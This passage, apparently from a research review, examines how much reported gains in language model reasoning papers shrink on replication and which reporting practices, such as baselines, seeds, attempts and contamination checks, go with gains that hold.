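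Average shrinkage also depends on which papers replicators choose. They prefer famous results, and a result often becomes famous because its gain was unusually large. In the earlier example, with one run on each side, expected retention is 0.48 for a reported gain of 15 points and 0.74 for a reported gain of 5 points, whose true value is about 3.7 on average. Gains in famous papers would therefore shrink more than gains in ordinary ones, even if the research were equally careful. Replicators also choose some papers because something looks wrong. Chandak and colleagues, for example, examined seven papers whose baselines they had reason to doubt.

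Selection may also make the table understate how much gains shrink. A model can be re-evaluated only if its developers release it, and they may be less willing to release a model if they doubt its results. The unreleased models might have done worse than those in the table.

The rows are also far from independent. All four reinforcement learning results for distilled models start from R1-Distill-1.5B and use the same 30 questions, so an error in the baseline shifts every gain. Tu and colleagues measured that baseline at 31.15%, about 2.5 points higher than Hochlehnert and colleagues had. With Hochlehnert's lower baseline, STILL-3's gain in the second re-test would have been 2.8 points instead of 0.3, and Open-RS3's would have been 2.2 instead of −0.2. All the results on MATH-500 use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had probably been trained on many of the questions. One team produced most of the results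 on self-correction and debate. Counting each row as a separate trial would make any average look far more certain than it is.

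## Which reporting practices go with gains that hold

No published study appears to have tested whether language model papers that follow particular reporting practices replicate better. Nearly all the advice given to language model researchers rests instead on statistical arguments that a practice removes a source of error.

The closest evidence is a count of how often reports use such practices. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 randomly chosen technical reports on open-weight language models. Eight included reruns of competing models under one setup, and four stated more than one training run. The reports made 73 claims to a new architecture or training method, and 19 of these came with a comparison that changed only the new part. Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. Türkoğlu did not check which claims were true, and notes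 that an untested claim may still be true.

### What went with success in machine learning at large

The best direct evidence is older than large language models. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers and succeeded with 162. He recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten of the features were significantly related to success.

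| Feature of the paper | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Needed one reading to implement | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| Needed two or three readings | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| Needed four or five readings | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| Needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Gave its settings (hyperparameters) | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| Did not give them | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Authors answered his emails | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Authors did not answer | 1 of 24 (4%) |
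| Required a computer cluster | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Authors had released code | 92 of 136 (68%) |
| Authors had not released code | 70 of 119 (59%) |

With 26 tests, chance alone should produce one or two significant results. Eight of the ten significant results would also pass a Bonferroni correction, so most of these relationships are probably real. The strongest, readability, is partly circular because Raff measured it by how often he had to read a paper, and a paper that is hard to implement gets read again. Whether a paper states its settings is a more useful predictor, because a reader can check that before trying to replicate the paper.

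Replication succeeded for 82% of papers with detailed, code-like descriptions of their algorithm and 73% of papers with none, but only 40% of those with a terse list of steps.

Releasing code made no significant difference (p = 0.21), but Raff deliberately never looked at the code. The result therefore suggests only that teams who release code do not describe their methods much better than other teams.

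One person made all the attempts, and he seldom suspected that a result was false. His predictors therefore concern whether a reader can rebuild a method, and are little help in judging whether its reported gain was overstated. Success also depends on patience, since one paper took him four and a half years of intermittent work. A follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), modelled how long each success took, but dates were available for only 90 of the 162.

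Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, used the authors' code where it was available. They took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that required unavailable data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the rest. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data, compared with five of the 15 with data only.

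Those widely quoted rates, 86% and 33%, come from only 22 papers. Their 95% confidence intervals are 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, respectively, and an exact test of the difference gives p = 0.06. The standard was also lenient, since a paper could count as reproduced after the team had completed one of its ten experiments. Gundersen and colleagues cite three other projects that did much worse with released code, repeating 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies they tried.

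The team also logged 20 kinds of problem. In five papers the dataset found online did not match the description, and four papers did not explain how the data was divided into training and test sets. The team could not reproduce any of those papers. Four other papers did not specify their random seeds, and the team reproduced all four. This does not show that seeds are unimportant, because the team could notice missing seeds only in papers that came with code, which were easier to reproduce anyway. Missing settings were a strong warning sign for Raff but mattered little here, where the team reproduced about four of the six affected papers.

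Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, applied the two rates to 56,800 conference papers. The share with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and they estimate from this that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. Nobody reran the experiments in those papers, so the estimate is subject to all the uncertainty of the original 22.

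In their data, code sharing grew by 4.2 percentage points a year before conferences began to introduce checklists in 2019, and by 5.8 points a year afterwards. Growth in hardware reporting increased far more, from 0.5 points a year to 7.6. Yet neither Raff nor Gundersen and colleagues found that describing the hardware was associated with successful replication. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports that papers with open code get higher reproducibility scores from reviewers, but reviewers give those scores without rerunning the experiments.

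### Many evaluation runs

For reasoning papers, the only available test is to compare individual practices with the cases that other teams have re-examined. Scores averaged over more attempts should fall less when re-tested. The number of attempts is known for six of the models that Tu and colleagues re-tested.

| Model | Parameters | Attempts per question | Fall in AIME'24 score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
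| AceReason | 14B | 64 | 1.3 |
| DAPO | 32B | 32 | −1.6 |
| Polaris | 7B | 32 | 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B | 16 | 4.6 |
| STILL-3 | 1.5B | 5 | 7.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.5B | 1 (disputed) | 15.8 |

Open-RS3 fell most, and its entry is disputed. Hochlehnert and colleagues list it with 32 attempts, while Tu and colleagues list it simply as pass@1. The scores in the original paper are whole numbers, so they almost certainly come from one attempt.

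That one entry greatly changes the rank correlation between attempts and the fall in score, which is −0.81 if Open-RS3 made one attempt and −0.39 if it made 32. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The correlation between model size and the fall is −0.82, about as strong as the first figure. With six models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant, so none of these is.

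The clearest counterexample is Polaris, whose score fell despite 32 attempts. More attempts cannot correct for a different prompt or a checkpoint chosen because it scored well. The stated number of attempts can also be misleading. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the s1.1 models with 64 attempts at temperature 0, where repeated attempts mostly produce the same text.

### Several training seeds

Training a method several times guards against mistaking a lucky run for a real gain, and the retraining experiments show that lucky runs occur. No one knows whether papers that report several seeds replicate better. CompPO and VEPO both kept their advantage over GRPO across several seeds, but their developers ran those experiments and no outside team has repeated them.

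Running several seeds does not guarantee that a gain will hold either. The runs show how much results vary only if the software uses the seeds, which it did not in the comparison of eight training algorithms. Even when it does, three seeds are often too few.

The practice is also too rare to study easily. In Türkoğlu's sample, only one paper in ten used several training runs. At that rate, if gains held up in 60% of those papers and 40% of the others, a study would need about 520 papers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

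### A baseline that matches official scores

Each point by which a paper understates its baseline adds a point to the reported gain. Correcting the baseline cut the MATH-500 gain from correct rewards by half and the gain from random rewards by more than two thirds. But critics chose these papers because their baselines looked wrong, so these cases do not show how common the problem is.

A sound baseline is necessary but not sufficient for a gain to hold. Open-RS3's gain on OlympiadBench vanished because the copied baseline was too low. Its gain on AIME'24 also vanished, even though that baseline was almost exactly right.

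Copying baseline scores from other papers is generally risky. Biderman and colleagues describe three implementations of MMLU that gave different scores and ranked the models differently. Sometimes there is no alternative, as when the developers of Llama compared it with Google's PaLM, which nobody outside Google could run.

Even a freshly run baseline can be too weak if nobody tunes it. The largest demonstration comes from outside language models. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied programs that learn to control robots or play games from recorded data. When they tuned every algorithm on every dataset, the rankings changed. The algorithm IQL overtook BCQ, which had beaten it under settings based on the original papers. Plain imitation of the recorded behaviour, often near the bottom of earlier rankings, became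 much more competitive.

### Matched budgets

Giving a method and its baseline the same number of model calls does not make a reported gain more likely to replicate. When debate was replicated, it kept most of its advantage over a single answer, which needed far fewer calls. It kept little of its advantage over a vote among three answers, which was the fairer comparison.

When a method gets more attempts than its baseline, anyone who repeats the comparison will probably find the gain again, and may still credit the method for what the extra attempts achieved. Matching the number of attempts is therefore essential for claiming that one method reasons better than another, though it doesn't much help predict whether a second team will find the same gain.

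### A test set newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised questions written after its training ended. The gain that LIMR, a reinforcement learning model, showed on AIME'24 disappeared on AIME'25, which was released after LIMR's base model. DeepScaleR gained about as much on the newer questions as on the older ones.

Thirty new questions are a weak test, because a smaller gain on them may easily be chance, as it may have been for STILL-3. An older test can also be clean. Minerva, for example, predates Qwen2.5 but shows almost no sign of having leaked into its training data. AIME'25 was new to Qwen2.5, but developers of later models may have trained on it.

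### Several model families

Training with random rewards raised scores on Qwen models but almost never on other model families, which is the best argument for testing more than one family. The original team tested other families and reported the results, which limited the claim from the start.

Testing on many models looks less helpful in prompting research. The Re-Reading paper covered both GPT and Llama 2 models, but Vaugrante and colleagues did not reproduce its gain for GPT-3.5 when they re-tested it. They count 17 models in the paper on "Let's think step by step", and most of that gain has since disappeared for models that reason unprompted, so testing a wide range of models from one year gives little protection against changes in the next year's models.

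### Released weights and outputs

Every re-tested model had been released, including Open-RS3, which did worst, so release cannot be tested as a predictor of whether gains hold. Replication success can be compared by the materials available. Salunkhe and colleagues' agents succeeded 41% of the time at best with code, data and weights, and 15% without code.

Few teams release the full text of their models' answers, though this would settle many disputes. In the comparison of eight training algorithms, whether fine-tuning had helped or harmed a 3B model depended only on the marking rule. An outsider who has the answers can re-mark them in minutes without running the model.

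### Why the practices are hard to separate

Released materials make a replication easier to carry out whether or not the finding is true, so a higher success rate among papers that release them may mean only that fewer attempts could not be completed. Success also depends on the skill of whoever repeats the work. *ReproBridge* (2026) notes that a capable agent may supply details missing from the paper and its code, in which case the success is partly due to the agent.

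Training cost also complicates the comparison. Open-RS3, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR rank in the same order by attempts per question, by training cost and by how much of their AIME'24 gain remained in the later re-test. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether careful measurement or longer training explains why DeepScaleR's gain held up. Longer training probably made its true gain larger, and more attempts per question made its published score more accurate.

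### Two checklists and what they cost

Hochlehnert and colleagues and Tu and colleagues each ended their re-tests with a list of requirements.

| Subject | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | At least ten seeds on small tests, with mean and standard deviation | At least three seeds, with confidence intervals or standard deviations |
| Settings | Tuned separately for each model, then fixed across tests | Shared by the trained model and its baseline |
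| Budget | Output limit long enough to avoid cutting answers off | Same number of attempts, with accuracy plotted against that number |
| Marking | A program that recognises equivalent answers | Several judging prompts wherever a model does the marking |
| Unanswered questions | Not covered | Refusals, accuracy on questions both models attempted, and calibration |
| Contamination | Not covered | A screen for leaked questions and at least one clean test |
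| Release | Code, prompts, outputs and a packaged software environment | Dataset versions, prompt templates and filtering rules |

(Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.)

The lists differ on whether to run both models with the same settings or tune each separately. Shared settings may suit one model better than the other, while separate tuning lets a team pick whichever temperature happened to score well on the test. Tuning both models with equal effort on other questions, such as those from an earlier year's AIME, would avoid both problems.

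Three seeds are also too few to reliably detect small gains on AIME. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as they did for the 1.5B distilled model, a gain has to exceed 7.7 points to be distinguishable from run-to-run noise with three seeds on each side, or 4.2 points with ten.

Following either list costs little for a small model. With the six tests that Hochlehnert and colleagues used, running each of the three short tests ten times and each of the others three times produces 5,341 answers per model, or 10,682 with the baseline. If an answer averages 10,000 tokens and one processor generates 5,000 tokens a second by working on many questions at once, the evaluation takes about six hours and costs about $12 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume. Using 32 attempts on every question would raise the cost to about $110. A 32B model might cost 20 times as much,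 and tuning the settings would add to that. Checks for leaked questions need only short outputs, but comparing a test with the training data is impossible when the developer keeps that data private.

Neither list explicitly includes multiple training runs, which are the main expense. Four more runs would cost about $170 for a project like Open-RS and $14,500 for one like DeepScaleR. A comparison between two training methods would need the extra runs for both.

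### Questions to put to a new paper

The questions below are ordered from best supported to least. "Counted" means that someone has compared success rates across many papers. "Cases" means that several replications of reasoning papers support the same conclusion. "Statistics" means that the reason is mainly theoretical.

1. Does the baseline score match what the model's developers and independent testers report under a good prompt? (Cases, with large effects.)
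2. Did the method and the baseline get the same number of calls or tokens? (Cases. This tests the explanation of a gain more than its size.)
3. Could a stranger rerun the work from the released code, data and stated settings? (Counted, but mostly outside language models, and about whether the work can be repeated at all.)
4. Does the gain also appear on questions published after the base model was trained, and on enough of them to detect it? (Cases.)
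5. Does it appear in more than one model family, including a recent one? (Cases, mixed.)
6. How many attempts per question lie behind each score, and how many prompts or checkpoints did the team try before choosing this one? (Statistics, with six suggestive cases.)
7. How many times did the team train each method, and did the seeds really change the runs? (Statistics. Nobody has tested this as a predictor.)
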